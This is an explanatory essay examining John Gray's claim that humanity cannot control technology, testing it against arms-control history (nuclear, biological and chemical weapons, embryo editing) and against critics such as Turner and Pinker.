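# John Gray's claim that humanity cannot control the technology it creates

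## What Gray claims and where he argues it

The British political philosopher John Gray holds that humanity cannot control the technology it creates. His best-known statement of the claim is "Why Humanity Will Never Master Technology", a section of a few pages in *Straw Dogs* (2002), his book about humans and other animals. Technology, he writes there, "is an event that has befallen the world". In this sense it is like an ice age or an epidemic, which happens to people, who then cope as best they can. Gray denies that anyone is in charge of the whole run of inventions and the uses people find for them, though he knows that engineers design engines and governments pay for laboratories. He has held this view for more than twenty years and has lately applied it to artificial intelligence, in essays up to April 2026.

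By 1976 Gray had a fellowship at Jesus College, Oxford. He later became a professor of politics at the university, then moved in 1998 to a chair in European thought at the London School of Economics. For more than a decade he was also close to the think tanks of the new right, according to *John Gray*, a profile by the novelist Will Self from the time *Straw Dogs* was published. By 1998 he had turned against them, and his book *False Dawn* treated the global free market and Marxism as two versions of the same utopian hope. He told Self that watching Margaret Thatcher's reformers from a distance had taught him that "the great initiators of history never know what it is that they're doing". In *Straw Dogs* he applies the same thought to inventions. He retired from academic life in 2008, according to Exeter College's *Exonian Professor John Gray (1968, PPE) on Desert Island Discs* (2018), and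 has written full time since then, partly as lead book reviewer of the *New Statesman*, a British political magazine.

### A book of fragments

*Straw Dogs* has an unusual form for a philosophical argument. In the acknowledgements, Gray describes its contents as fragments, though not unsystematic ones, which people can read in order or dip into. The section on technology runs to fewer than a thousand words, and a good part of it is a quotation from the computer scientist Bill Joy. A *Publishers Weekly* review, which appears on the book's page at its American publisher, Macmillan, called the pieces "mini-essays". A critic in The New York Review of Books criticized Gray's recent books for consisting largely of other people's words, quoted or paraphrased, with little commentary. Gray says he quotes to illustrate an unfamiliar way of thinking, not to borrow anyone's authority.

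In *John Gray in Conversation with Nick Hackworth* (2003), Gray said that the book was "not meant as a contribution to academic philosophy" and that, as far as he knew, no academic journal had reviewed it. He had tried to write for the average reader, though Self, an admirer, doubted that the average reader would keep up with the references. In *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism* (2023), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he had left university life partly to reach people other than his colleagues, and to write in forms that they did not accept.

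Gray's way of arguing makes it harder to assess whether the claim is true. An academic paper would define "control", specify who would have to exercise it, and answer the obvious objections. Gray asserts something, gives an example and moves on. For instance, he writes that "humanity" does not exist and concludes that it cannot control technology, but he never states the premise that would connect the two, that only a single agent could control a technology. The reader has to supply it, and may construct a better or worse argument than the one Gray had in mind. The rest of the chapter, the foreword he added to the paperback in 2003, and the interviews with Hackworth and Cowen help clarify what he meant.

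### Humanism and where it comes from

Throughout the book, Gray attacks humanism, by which he means belief in progress rather than the more usual sense of a non-religious ethics centred on human welfare. Humanists in Gray's sense believe that the powers science supplies will let humans escape the limits of other animals' lives and take charge of their own future. Gray thinks nearly everybody now believes this, whether or not they have ever used the word "humanist". The belief includes confidence that humanity can master its technology, since technology is supposed to be the means of escape.

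Gray traces the belief to Christianity. He says people in pre-Christian Europe expected the future to be like the past. They thought that knowledge might grow but ethics would stay much the same, and that history ran in cycles with no overall meaning. Christians replaced the cycles with a story of sin and redemption, and offered salvation to everyone. In the early 1800s, the French Positivists Henri Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte devised a "Religion of Humanity", in which science would bring about a universal civilisation. Gray argues that their influence on John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx carried the Christian promise, without God, into both liberalism and socialism. He told Hackworth that such a worldview could not have developed in China, India or Japan.

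This history is very compressed, and the argument proves less than Gray suggests, because a belief can have a religious origin and still be true. Gray relies on this himself. A few pages later in the same chapter, he argues that modern science grew out of faith, magic and trickery, yet he does not conclude that physics is false, and he called scientific progress "just a fact" to Hackworth. Humanism's Christian origins might explain why people cling to the hope of mastering technology when the evidence for it is poor, but they cannot show that the evidence is poor.

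### What Darwin is supposed to prove

Gray argues from biology. Nobody speaks of a time when whales or gorillas will be masters of their destinies, he remarks, and he asks why we speak of humans that way. Darwin's lesson, as he reads it, is that species are only assemblies of genes, interacting at random with each other and with their changing surroundings. They have no purposes and make no decisions. "At random" is loose, because natural selection is the part of Darwin's theory that is not random, but Gray's point still holds because selection has no aims either. He put it more carefully to Cowen, saying that the human species is no more an agent than any other species and that people who talk of humanity doing things are making a category error. In his view, there are only many humans, in different groups and traditions, and even a single person has conflicting purposes.

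Gray's best illustration comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who expected genetic engineering to let humanity choose its own heredity and so control its fate. Gray agrees that scientists may well remodel human nature over the coming century, but he expects it to happen haphazardly, as a result of struggles between big business, organised crime and the hidden parts of government. The example clarifies his claim about control. He does not doubt that the technique works and that its use would change the species, but he thinks the species would not have chosen the change.

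In the 2003 foreword, Gray explains that he uses Darwinism "strategically", to break up the humanist worldview, and that he does not regard the current orthodoxy as a final account of the human animal. So he is arguing with people who accept Darwin and also believe in progress. He has a point against them, since nothing in biology gives a species a will. But parliaments and treaty organisations are not species, and what they can do is a question for politics and history that Darwin's theory leaves open.

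### Power without control

Gray defines progress as improvement that lasts and builds on itself. He finds it in science and technology, but in ethics and politics, according to the foreword, one generation may lose what the previous one gained. Science has lengthened lives and raised living standards, but it has also let people destroy each other and the Earth on a larger scale than before. The rest of his argument depends on a distinction he drew with Hackworth between power and control. Growing knowledge gives humans more and more power over the world, but that power does not by itself give them control.

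Gray's position has shifted a little. In 2003 he wrote that outside science progress "is simply a myth", but in 2023 he told Cowen that ethical and political progress does occur and is only much more fragile than scientific progress. He has also become gloomier about science. He had told Hackworth that science was now so global that its advance would continue and nothing would be lost, but he told Cowen that even scientific and technological progress can go into reverse, and often does when a civilisation collapses. This second change bears on his claim about control, because if know-how can disappear, a technology can come to an end, though through collapse rather than human control.

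Cowen objected that South Korea in 1960 was as poor as central Africa, and that its people believed in progress and made it happen. Gray answered that history is full of fifty-year stretches in which things got much better until a war or a plague wiped out the gains, and that economists and social theorists work from the last 300 years, which is a very small sample. This seems right as a warning against extrapolation, but it also makes his thesis very hard to test, because any gain, however long it has lasted, could still be lost.

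### Three arguments in a few pages

In his pages on technology, Gray makes three separate arguments without distinguishing them. One is that nobody can enforce a ban everywhere, because humanity cannot decide or act collectively, the most powerful states will not accept real limits on their sovereignty, and the knowledge behind new weapons spreads until small groups can use it. Another is that human nature does not improve as tools do, so people will use each new power for all their old purposes, including atrocities. The last, which Gray calls the "deeper reason", is that once a technology enters human life, it changes that life in ways nobody can fully understand.

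Answering one of these arguments would not answer the others. A world government with real powers would answer the argument about who is in control, but its officials would still be fallible people who could not see far ahead. If everyone became wise and kind, they might still not know how a new machine would affect their grandchildren's lives. Perfect foresight would not help people who had no means of acting on it.

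Gray also uses the word "technology" very broadly. In the next section of the chapter, he writes that it is as old as life on Earth and not a human artefact at all. He points to leaf-cutter ants, which farm fungus in underground nests, and says that cities are no more artificial than beehives and the internet is as natural as a spider's web. If technology includes all of this, then no one controls it, just as no one controls the building of nests. But governments usually try to control specific technologies, such as enriched uranium or a particular way of altering an embryo, and Gray's broad definition doesn't show whether they can.

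### Which kind of control Gray rules out

Gray writes, "Controls on technology cannot be enforced." The surrounding passage qualifies this sentence, which on its own seems to overlook controls such as driving licences and drug approvals. He says that some countries may forbid the genetic modification of crops, animals or humans, but that it will go ahead in others. He allows that it may be possible to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of the most unstable states. He also blames governments for ceding so much control over new technology to the market, which implies that they had some control to cede.

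Global control means steering or stopping a technology everywhere and for good, while partial control means limiting, delaying or directing it in some places or for some time. Gray denies that global control is possible but leaves room for partial control, which his idea of politics practically requires. In the foreword he calls political programmes "modest devices for coping with recurring evils". He granted to Hackworth that people might become a little wiser and that it may be possible to eradicate some evils, like smallpox, though he expected a different version to turn up. Self reports that Gray asks of any social policy how to manage the thing in the least damaging way.

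The distinction determines what would count as evidence against him. A counterexample would be a technology that people could build and had reason to want, but that everyone gave up permanently. A country that bans human cloning and enforces the ban for thirty years does not qualify, since scientists elsewhere can carry on. No case could fully meet the standard today, because nobody can yet know that a technology has been given up for good. Read this way, Gray's claim is easier to defend than his wording suggests, but it is also somewhat less troubling, because a ban that held in most countries for fifty years might save a great many lives even if humanity still could not control technology.

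### Why he does not side with the Greens

Gray connects modern technology with the Holocaust and the gulag, but he does not call for getting rid of it. He argues that Green thinkers understand that humans can never be masters of the Earth, yet their "Luddite struggle against technology" revives the illusion of mastery by assuming that people can make the world an instrument of their purposes. He finds the same assumption in the hope that humanity will become the wise steward of the planet. His reasoning is consistent, because giving up a technology everywhere and for good would require the kind of global control he says humanity lacks.

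Gray also objects on practical grounds. He told Hackworth that he likes to ask "green-humanists" whether eight billion people could live indefinitely on wind power. He thinks they could not, and concludes that a serious attempt to lighten the human burden on the Earth would involve a much smaller population, which shows how utopian the project is. Late in *Straw Dogs*, in a passage that Self quotes, Gray describes a world where a few humans use advanced technology to live in balance with the rest of life. He judges it scientifically feasible but "humanly unimaginable".

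This has not made him oppose environmental policy. In an interview, Times Higher Education's *History goes on; human beings don't change very much*, he counted Greens who want to take people back to nature among the sellers of ersatz religion, but said he would still stand by most of the agenda for "Green conservatism" he wrote in 1993. He remains interested in the quarrel between Greens and technology. *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (Gray, 2025) reviews a book by a former ecologist who blames technology for a coming climate apocalypse.

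An environmentalist who reviewed *Straw Dogs* on the blog How to Save the World reluctantly accepted most of its argument, but asked whether it gives people a convenient excuse to stop trying. Gray in effect answers this in the book, where he writes that people who struggle to conserve what is left of the natural world do it out of love for living things, not because they believe they can succeed. That may well be true of conservationists, but it does not much help a government decide whether a particular restriction is worth attempting. That decision depends more on who can enforce what, and for how long, than on motive.

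## The argument that no one exists who could control technology

Put in order, with the missing first premise supplied, Gray's argument about enforcement runs as follows:

1. To steer or stop a technology everywhere and for good, there would have to be an agent with a common purpose that could decide for everyone and enforce the decision.
2. Humanity is not such an agent. There are only humans, "driven by conflicting needs and illusions".
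3. States can act, but there are nearly two hundred of them, most are unstable, and the most powerful will not accept any fundamental limit on their sovereignty.
4. The knowledge behind new weapons is cheap and spreads, so that in time small groups outside any government's control can use it.
5. Therefore nobody can enforce controls on technology.

Gray gives most weight to the spread of knowledge. He writes that "technology itself", rather than the number of states, makes technology ungovernable. If he is right, a world government would also struggle to control it, because it would have to find every small laboratory where somebody was designing a virus. National governments have police and courts, yet they have not got rid of illegal drugs. If the knowledge did not spread, the lack of a world government would matter less, since the few states able to build a weapon could bargain with each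 other. Gray's argument therefore depends rather little on the most striking line in the passage, his claim that humanity does not exist.

### Bill Joy and the spread of knowledge

Gray supports the premise about knowledge mainly by quoting Bill Joy, who was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) compared twentieth-century weapons with those he expected in the twenty-first. A state needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear bomb, and biological and chemical programmes also tended to be large. Joy thought that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) would remove these obstacles, so that individuals or small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

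Joy thought self-replication made the danger worse. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered virus or a tiny self-copying machine can spread from a single release. He had in mind Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family with a contagious disease. He also pointed out that government laboratories had developed the older weapons, largely for military use, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale.

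Gray blames the spread of knowledge more than bad policy, because a better government could leave less to the market, but nobody can make the world forget how to do something. The two are less separate than he suggests, since policy affects how fast knowledge spreads. In the 1970s, Dutch security failed to stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from taking designs for uranium centrifuges out of the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

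Gray does not mention that Joy drew a different practical conclusion. Joy wanted "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He proposed inspecting companies as well as military sites, on an unprecedented scale, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. As he tells it, the United States saw that these weapons would take great effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so it was safer not to create them. The ease of copying, which Gray treats only as a reason why restraint fails, gave a powerful state a reason to stop in this case.

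Joy also wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species, what we wanted". Gray would answer that a species cannot agree on anything, and his is the stronger argument on this point. But the American decision did not require the species to agree. One government made it, and others later signed a treaty.

It is unclear how far knowledge alone is enough. Joy thought scientists would quite likely achieve molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything and copy themselves, within twenty years, but they had not done so by 2020. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. When it killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used sarin, a nerve gas. The sect could read the scientific literature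 but lacked the practical skill to turn a microbe into a weapon. This barrier has been getting lower. In 2017, a small Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Gray's "free" was an exaggeration in 2002, but he was right about the trend.

### How long a ban could last

Whether a ban holds depends heavily on how many people or governments are able to break it, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that *n* actors have the means to build something forbidden, and that each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that one actor complies for a year is 0.99, so the chance that all of them comply for 20 years is 0.99^(20*n*).

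| Capable actors | Chance the ban holds for 20 years | Chance it holds for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 3 | 55% | 5% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 50 | 0.004% | practically zero |

Gray could cite these figures as strong support. Even if each of ten actors is 99% likely to comply with a ban in any given year, the ban will probably fail within a generation. The chance of at least one defection is what matters when a single defector can cause the disaster, as with a contagious virus. Over a long enough period, even a ban on one actor fails if the yearly risk never falls to zero. Global control has to last permanently, so the arithmetic alone implies that it will fail.

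His critics can use the same formula. Keeping the number of capable actors at three instead of ten makes the ban four times as likely to last 20 years. Governments can also try to lower each actor's yearly risk of cheating through inspections, threats and rewards. If ten actors each had a 0.1% chance of cheating each year, the ban would have an 82% chance of holding for 20 years, the same as for one actor at 1%. But Gray argues that the number of capable actors keeps rising as technology spreads, so the yearly risk per actor has to keep falling for the ban to remain as likely to hold.

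Two of the assumptions are unrealistic. Breaches are not independent, since the same crisis may tempt several governments at once, and one country's bomb gives its neighbour a reason to want one. The formula also treats the first breach as the end of the ban. That may be fair for an engineered plague, but the world has kept limiting nuclear weapons despite several breaches.

### Whether states can act where the species cannot

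Gray's premise about humanity is close to a standard view in the philosophy of groups. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, examines whether companies, churches and states are real agents or collections of people "that give a misleading impression of unity" (LSE's announcement of the book, *Now available*, 2011). In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List says an agent must have something that works as beliefs, something that works as goals, and the capacity to act on its goals in line with its beliefs. A thermostat meets these conditions minimally. Firms, courts and states can meet them too, but a crowd of pedestrians who accidentally cause a stampede cannot.

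Champagne (2014), in a review of the book, retells an example that shows why a crowd needs organisation before it can have a view of its own. Three people vote on a budget. One wants to raise taxes, another wants to cut spending, and the third wants neither. A majority rejects each proposal, but a majority also votes to do one or the other. The group contradicts itself even though each voter is consistent. A committee can notice the problem and vote again, but the world's population has no procedure for doing so.

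Stephanie Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, uses a less demanding standard, under which five friends deciding where to have lunch can count as an agent if they share a way of deciding and commit to abiding by the result. States easily meet this standard. If the British state decides that schools will teach evolution, a teacher who does not believe in it will teach it anyway, and the state's decision helps explain what he does. Some intergovernmental organisations also meet the standard, but "the West" and "the affluent" do not. According to the philosopher Cristian Rettig, it is widely accepted in this literature that humanity is not a group agent either.

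So specialists would largely grant Gray his second premise. The weak point is his unstated first premise, that control requires a single agent. Several agents can agree on a rule and each enforce it at home, as states do with air traffic. They can also create a new agent. Bill Wringe's *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents* (2025) discusses harms that no existing agent could have prevented, though people could have formed an agent that would have prevented them. Governments have created such agents for dangerous technologies. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997, and both have inspectors and budgets.

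Champagne doubts that arranging people in the right way produces anything new, and he complains that List and Pettit fall back on saying it is useful to treat a group "as if" it were an agent. If he is right, Britain is no more an agent than humanity is. But Britain can still ban things, because it has laws, officials and habits of obedience that humanity mostly lacks. Control therefore doesn't depend on whether a group is an agent in some deep sense.

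This moves the dispute to Gray's premise about sovereignty, which is easier to defend. *Moral Agency and International Society* (2001) observes that no body has the legal right to act for international society as a whole, though groups of states may authorise themselves to act as "coalitions of the willing". The UN Security Council is the closest thing to such a body. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, the forces that worry Gray. But any of its five permanent members can veto a measure against itself, and many of the states that have to pass the laws are the weak or corrupt ones he describes. Gray argued in the New Statesman (2023) that rivalry between states, and between companies, left no chance of a pause in AI research.

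Coalitions can act without everyone's consent. According to a 2014 post on the website of the journal Ethics & International Affairs, their members are about as committed to joint decisions as members of any group can reasonably be expected to be. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme. The coalition didn't need anyone to act on behalf of all humanity to stop that shipment, but it stopped only one buyer, after Khan's network had already supplied others.

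### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, making nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

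Global control of nuclear weapons failed almost at once. Joy recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the first atomic bomb, worked on a proposal to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. A version of it, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946, but states never adopted it. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949. States have since established substantial, though partial, control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and accepts inspections.

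It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed, so the lower number does not prove him wrong, and many countries either never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one. Gray names Japan, with the United States and China, as a power that will not accept fundamental limits on its sovereignty. Japan has advanced nuclear industries and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it stored in Europe. Yet it joined the treaty in 1976 and has never built a weapon. American protection surely helps explain this, and Japan could change its mind, but it has accepted a serious limit on its freedom of action for fifty years.

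Gray's concession about keeping nuclear weapons from the most unstable states makes sense, because enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to make and fairly easy to detect, which limits how many actors can build a bomb. But the concession may be too generous, since Pakistan, which was not very stable, tested a bomb four years before *Straw Dogs* came out, and North Korea, which was poor and isolated, tested one four years after.

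### Biological and chemical weapons

The record on biological weapons is much closer to what Gray would expect. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, opened for signature in 1972. Joy called the American decision a "shining example". But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth only in 1992.

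The convention has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years planning one, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001, partly to protect its biodefence work and partly to protect companies' trade secrets. Joy had predicted resistance over trade secrets a year earlier. The convention therefore failed from the start as an attempt at global control. It has had some value as partial control, since the states that obeyed it closed their programmes and no government now openly defends having such weapons. But neither the treaty nor the stigma does much to stop a small group that wants to cause a plague, which is the case Gray cares about most.

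Chemical weapons are the best evidence against Gray's claim, because states that disliked and distrusted each other gave up an entire class of weapons under inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. The OPCW can inspect their declared sites and chemical industries. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that governments had declared.

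The Chemical Weapons Convention's record of destruction covers only declared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, but in March 2018 a Russian nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside the treaty. So this is also partial control, though it comes closer to global control than anything else in the record. Gas was also easier to control than some other technologies, because it is of limited use against a modern army with protective equipment, and generals did not much mind giving it up.

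### Edited embryos

Gray expected the genetic modification of humans to go ahead in countries that did not forbid it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Because he edited them as embryos, the girls could pass the change on to their children, which distinguishes this germline editing from ordinary gene therapy. A third edited child was born the following year.

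Gray was wrong about one detail, since China's rules already forbade what He Jiankui did. The breach happened under a strong state that had a ban, which is worse for the prospect of control than what Gray predicted, but the state's response is more encouraging. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Some seventy countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though no worldwide treaty does. The prohibition failed as global control with the first birth, but it was more successful as partial control, since He's announcement did not lead to an open trade in edited babies in the years that followed.

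The calculation about bans helps explain the result. Many fertility clinics could attempt the procedure, but the temptation has been weak. Nobody could promise parents that an edit was safe, and doctors can usually prevent an inherited disease by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Three births also do not endanger everyone else the way an engineered virus would. In 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe. If it can, parents will have a much better reason to look for a country that allows it.

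## The argument from human nature and unforeseen effects

Even if governments set up a world authority that could find every secret laboratory and close every rogue clinic, people would still run it and decide how to use the technologies it allowed. Gray thinks this alone rules out control, because "the human animal will stay the same" while its knowledge and power grow. In *Straw Dogs*, he writes that technical progress leaves one problem unsolved, the frailty of human nature, which he calls insoluble.

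He therefore expects people to use new powers for old purposes, good and bad. Genetic engineering may eradicate age-old diseases, but it is also likely to be "the technology of choice in future genocides". If cloning people becomes possible, someone will breed soldiers without normal human emotions. He is certain that people will use this century's technologies to commit atrocious crimes.

Gray's description of the problem as "insoluble" seems hard to reconcile with his view, earlier in the same chapter, that scientists may well remodel human nature. If they can change it, they could in principle make it less frail. He would presumably answer that the people doing the remodelling would be as frail as everyone else. That is a good reason to expect them to do it badly, but it does not show that the problem cannot be solved.

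Gray (2011) later described human nature more carefully in *Delusions of peace*, denying that an inborn instinct of aggression has always driven humans. He held that some inherited impulses incline them to conflict and others to cooperation, but he followed Thomas Hobbes in thinking that scarcity and uncertainty would cause repeated conflict anyway. This version is more plausible, but it also gives governments more ways to reduce conflict, since scarcity and uncertainty vary a great deal. Sweden spent much of the seventeenth century at war but has not gone to war with another country since 1814, without any apparent change in the nature of its people.

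### Railways, gas and the camps

Gray takes his evidence from the twentieth century. He writes that pogroms are as old as Christendom, but that the Holocaust could not have happened without railways, the telegraph and poison gas. Tyranny is also old, but Stalin and Mao could not have built their camps without modern transport and communication. He concludes that humanity's worst crimes were possible only with modern technology.

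Gray is right that technology extended the reach of the Holocaust. In 1944, trains carried about 440,000 Jews out of Hungary in under two months, most of them to Auschwitz, where the SS gassed the majority on arrival with a pesticide. But the Nazis also killed on an enormous scale without gas. German units and their helpers shot at least 1.5 million Jews, often beside pits near the victims' homes. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, though radio broadcasts urged them on.

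The Soviet camps also fit Gray's account fairly well. The tsars had marched convicts to Siberia on foot, but about 18 million people passed through Stalin's camps. A February 2026 review in the New Statesman describes the gulag as both a means of repression and a huge state enterprise for extracting gold, timber and coal. The writer Varlam Shalamov, who survived 15 years in the camps, reported that dead prisoners had tags on their toes or thumbs so that officials could count them. An operation of this size needed railways, telegrams and ledgers, even if prisoners did much of the digging by hand.

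Gray's generalisation is too strong, though. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out in Witchalls's interview *Steven Pinker* that the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed 20 million people, and China had no railways at the time. Gray could reply that famine and disease killed many of them, which is different from a state hunting down a whole population across a continent. Modern technology seems necessary for that kind of crime, but not for mass death in general.

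Modern technology is also not sufficient for genocide. Germany had railways for a century before the Nazis used them for deportations, and most countries with railways have never committed a genocide. To predict future crimes, Gray has to add that somebody will always want to commit them and will get the chance. As with bans, small yearly risks add up, which supports Gray's case. In one sense his prediction has already come true. Military officers in Myanmar spread hatred of the Rohingya minority on Facebook before the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country in 2017.

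But although some atrocity is nearly certain, we can infer little from that about how many there will be, how large they will be, or whether the same technology will save more people than it kills. Most of the century is still to come, but so far nobody is known to have used genetic engineering in a genocide, and doctors have used approved gene-editing treatments for sickle-cell disease since 2023.

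### Whether politics can keep up

The British businessman Adair Turner made this question of degree his main objection. Gray had remarked in a review of Turner's book that it assumed the world would avoid large-scale war. In *Anti anti-humanism*, Turner (2003) replied that the book was about political economy, and that he thought the chances of someone using nuclear weapons this century were "depressingly high". He objected to Gray's certainty, and to his contrast between a limitless ability to invent machines and a total inability to design better social arrangements. Turner argued that parliaments and treaties are far more complex than the social organisation of bees, just as cars are far more complex than the tools some animals use.

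Turner accepts that technology may advance faster than politics, but he explains the gap differently. Reformers cannot isolate a social problem in a laboratory, people's aims conflict, and nobody can predict all the consequences of a policy. These difficulties limit political progress but do not prevent it. He therefore asks whether political ability is growing enough to balance destructive power, and whether people can apply that ability worldwide. This is a better question than whether human nature has changed, because the answer can differ from one technology to another.

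Some of Turner's own examples have held up better than others. He wrote that Britain could cut its carbon emissions by 60% by 2050 at little cost. By 2024 its greenhouse gas emissions were about half their 1990 level, though partly because some industry had moved abroad. He also wrote that the prospect of war within Europe was more distant than in any previous century. That claim looks much less secure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

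The critic Richard King, in *Prophet of gloom*, asks why animals rational enough to create science cannot use their reason to improve their institutions. Gray's best answer is that scientific results survive in books and machines even if a generation behaves foolishly, but a court or a treaty works only while people keep supporting it. A government can withdraw from a treaty in a few months, for example, but the knowledge of nuclear physics would remain. This answer fits the milder view of ethical progress that Gray gave Cowen.

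Turner also calls Gray as deterministic as the creeds he attacks, citing his uses of "bound", "unavoidable" and "certain". Gray can answer that he predicts recurrence, not a final destination, much as a doctor can be sure that influenza will return without believing in a law of history. But a prediction this loose is hard to refute. Ian Hargreaves complained in New Humanist that *Straw Dogs*, like Ecclesiastes, could seem consistent with almost any development. Gray's view of population is specific enough to check. He thought a large-scale collapse in human numbers was the most likely outcome and quoted a forecast of between half a billion and a billion people by 2150. Turner thought numbers might stabilise, and United Nations projections now show a peak of about 10 billion in the 2080s.

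In *Gray's Anatomy*, published in The Nation, Danny Postel objects that Gray blames the species for what particular institutions do. Gray writes that environmental destruction comes from "an exceptionally rapacious primate" and not from capitalism or any flaw in institutions, a claim Postel thinks will please industrialists. Gray has evidence that the problem is older than industry. North America lost over 70% of its large mammals after humans arrived, and he blames hunting for most of the extinctions. But he also says the Inuit and the Bushmen lived in balance with their surroundings for long periods. They belong to the same species, so something else must explain the difference.

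Postel also accuses Gray of recommending "complete political passivity". That would not make Gray wrong, since a discouraging belief can be true. Turner makes a stronger version of the complaint, arguing that pessimism drives people out of politics, which makes bad outcomes more likely. Gray defends himself by saying that he recommends modest politics, not inaction, although *Straw Dogs* contains much more about the futility of political hopes than about what modest politics can achieve.

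The literary critic Terry Eagleton mocked the book in *The Guardian* in 2002 for scoffing at progress for 150 pages before admitting that there was something to be said for anaesthetics. He thought Gray had picked an easy opponent, a starry-eyed rationalist of a kind that died out with John Stuart Mill. Gray can reply that anaesthetics are technical progress, which he has always accepted. But he also counts clean water and flush toilets as blessings, and there the technical achievement is hard to separate from the political one, because both depend on city governments that raise taxes and maintain sewers for generations.

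### The dispute with Steven Pinker

Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. In his Edge class *A History of Violence* (2011), he put violent deaths at about 15% of all deaths in societies without states, 3% in the twentieth century, and 0.03% in the first decade of the twenty-first. If he is right, people can become much less violent without any change in their nature. Gray replied that rich countries had exported their conflicts much as they exported their pollution, and that the great powers had pursued their rivalries through wars in places such as Korea, Angola and Afghanistan. He thought the trends behind the peace, such as growing wealth, could be reversed.

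Gray and Pinker argued again in *The Guardian* in March 2015, after Gray called Pinker's statistics murky and said they left out many casualties. Pinker answered that by the time of the Korean War the rate of battle deaths per person was less than a tenth of its Second World War peak, and that by the mid-2000s it had fallen to about a hundredth of the Korean War rate. Even large errors in the counts would not erase a decline that steep. He added that proxy wars are much smaller than wars between great powers, and compared the 8.5 million battle deaths of the First World War with 5,000 deaths in eastern Ukraine. "Steven Pinker, John Gray and the End of War", by the science journalist John Horgan in *Scientific American*, called Gray's denial of progress absurd but agreed that one nuclear detonation could shatter the peace.

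A few enormous wars account for most war deaths. The median war between states since 1823 caused about 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million, roughly 2,100 times as many. A few quiet decades may therefore mean only that no giant war happened to start. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this possibility with 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. Of the wars he classed as large, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, 19 began between 1823 and 1939 (about one every six years), but only five between 1940 and 2003 (about one every 13 years).

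Clauset then simulated histories in which the danger of war never changed. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. About 62% of the simulations contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real postwar peace. In this model, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of occurring in any century. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before statisticians could rule out luck by the usual standard.

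This does not prove that the danger is constant, and Clauset says a moderate change could still be hidden in the data. The result also depends on the measure. Pinker divides deaths by population. Clauset uses absolute numbers because world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) concludes that the statistics support Gray, but *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) points to other research that finds a downward trend.

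In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to the statistician Nassim Taleb, Pinker also looks beyond the death counts, noting that conscription has shrunk, that territorial conquest has almost disappeared, and that developed states no longer plan for war with each other. If nothing had changed, France and Germany would be as likely to fight now as in earlier centuries, which is very hard to believe. This is persuasive about western Europe, but less so about the world as a whole.

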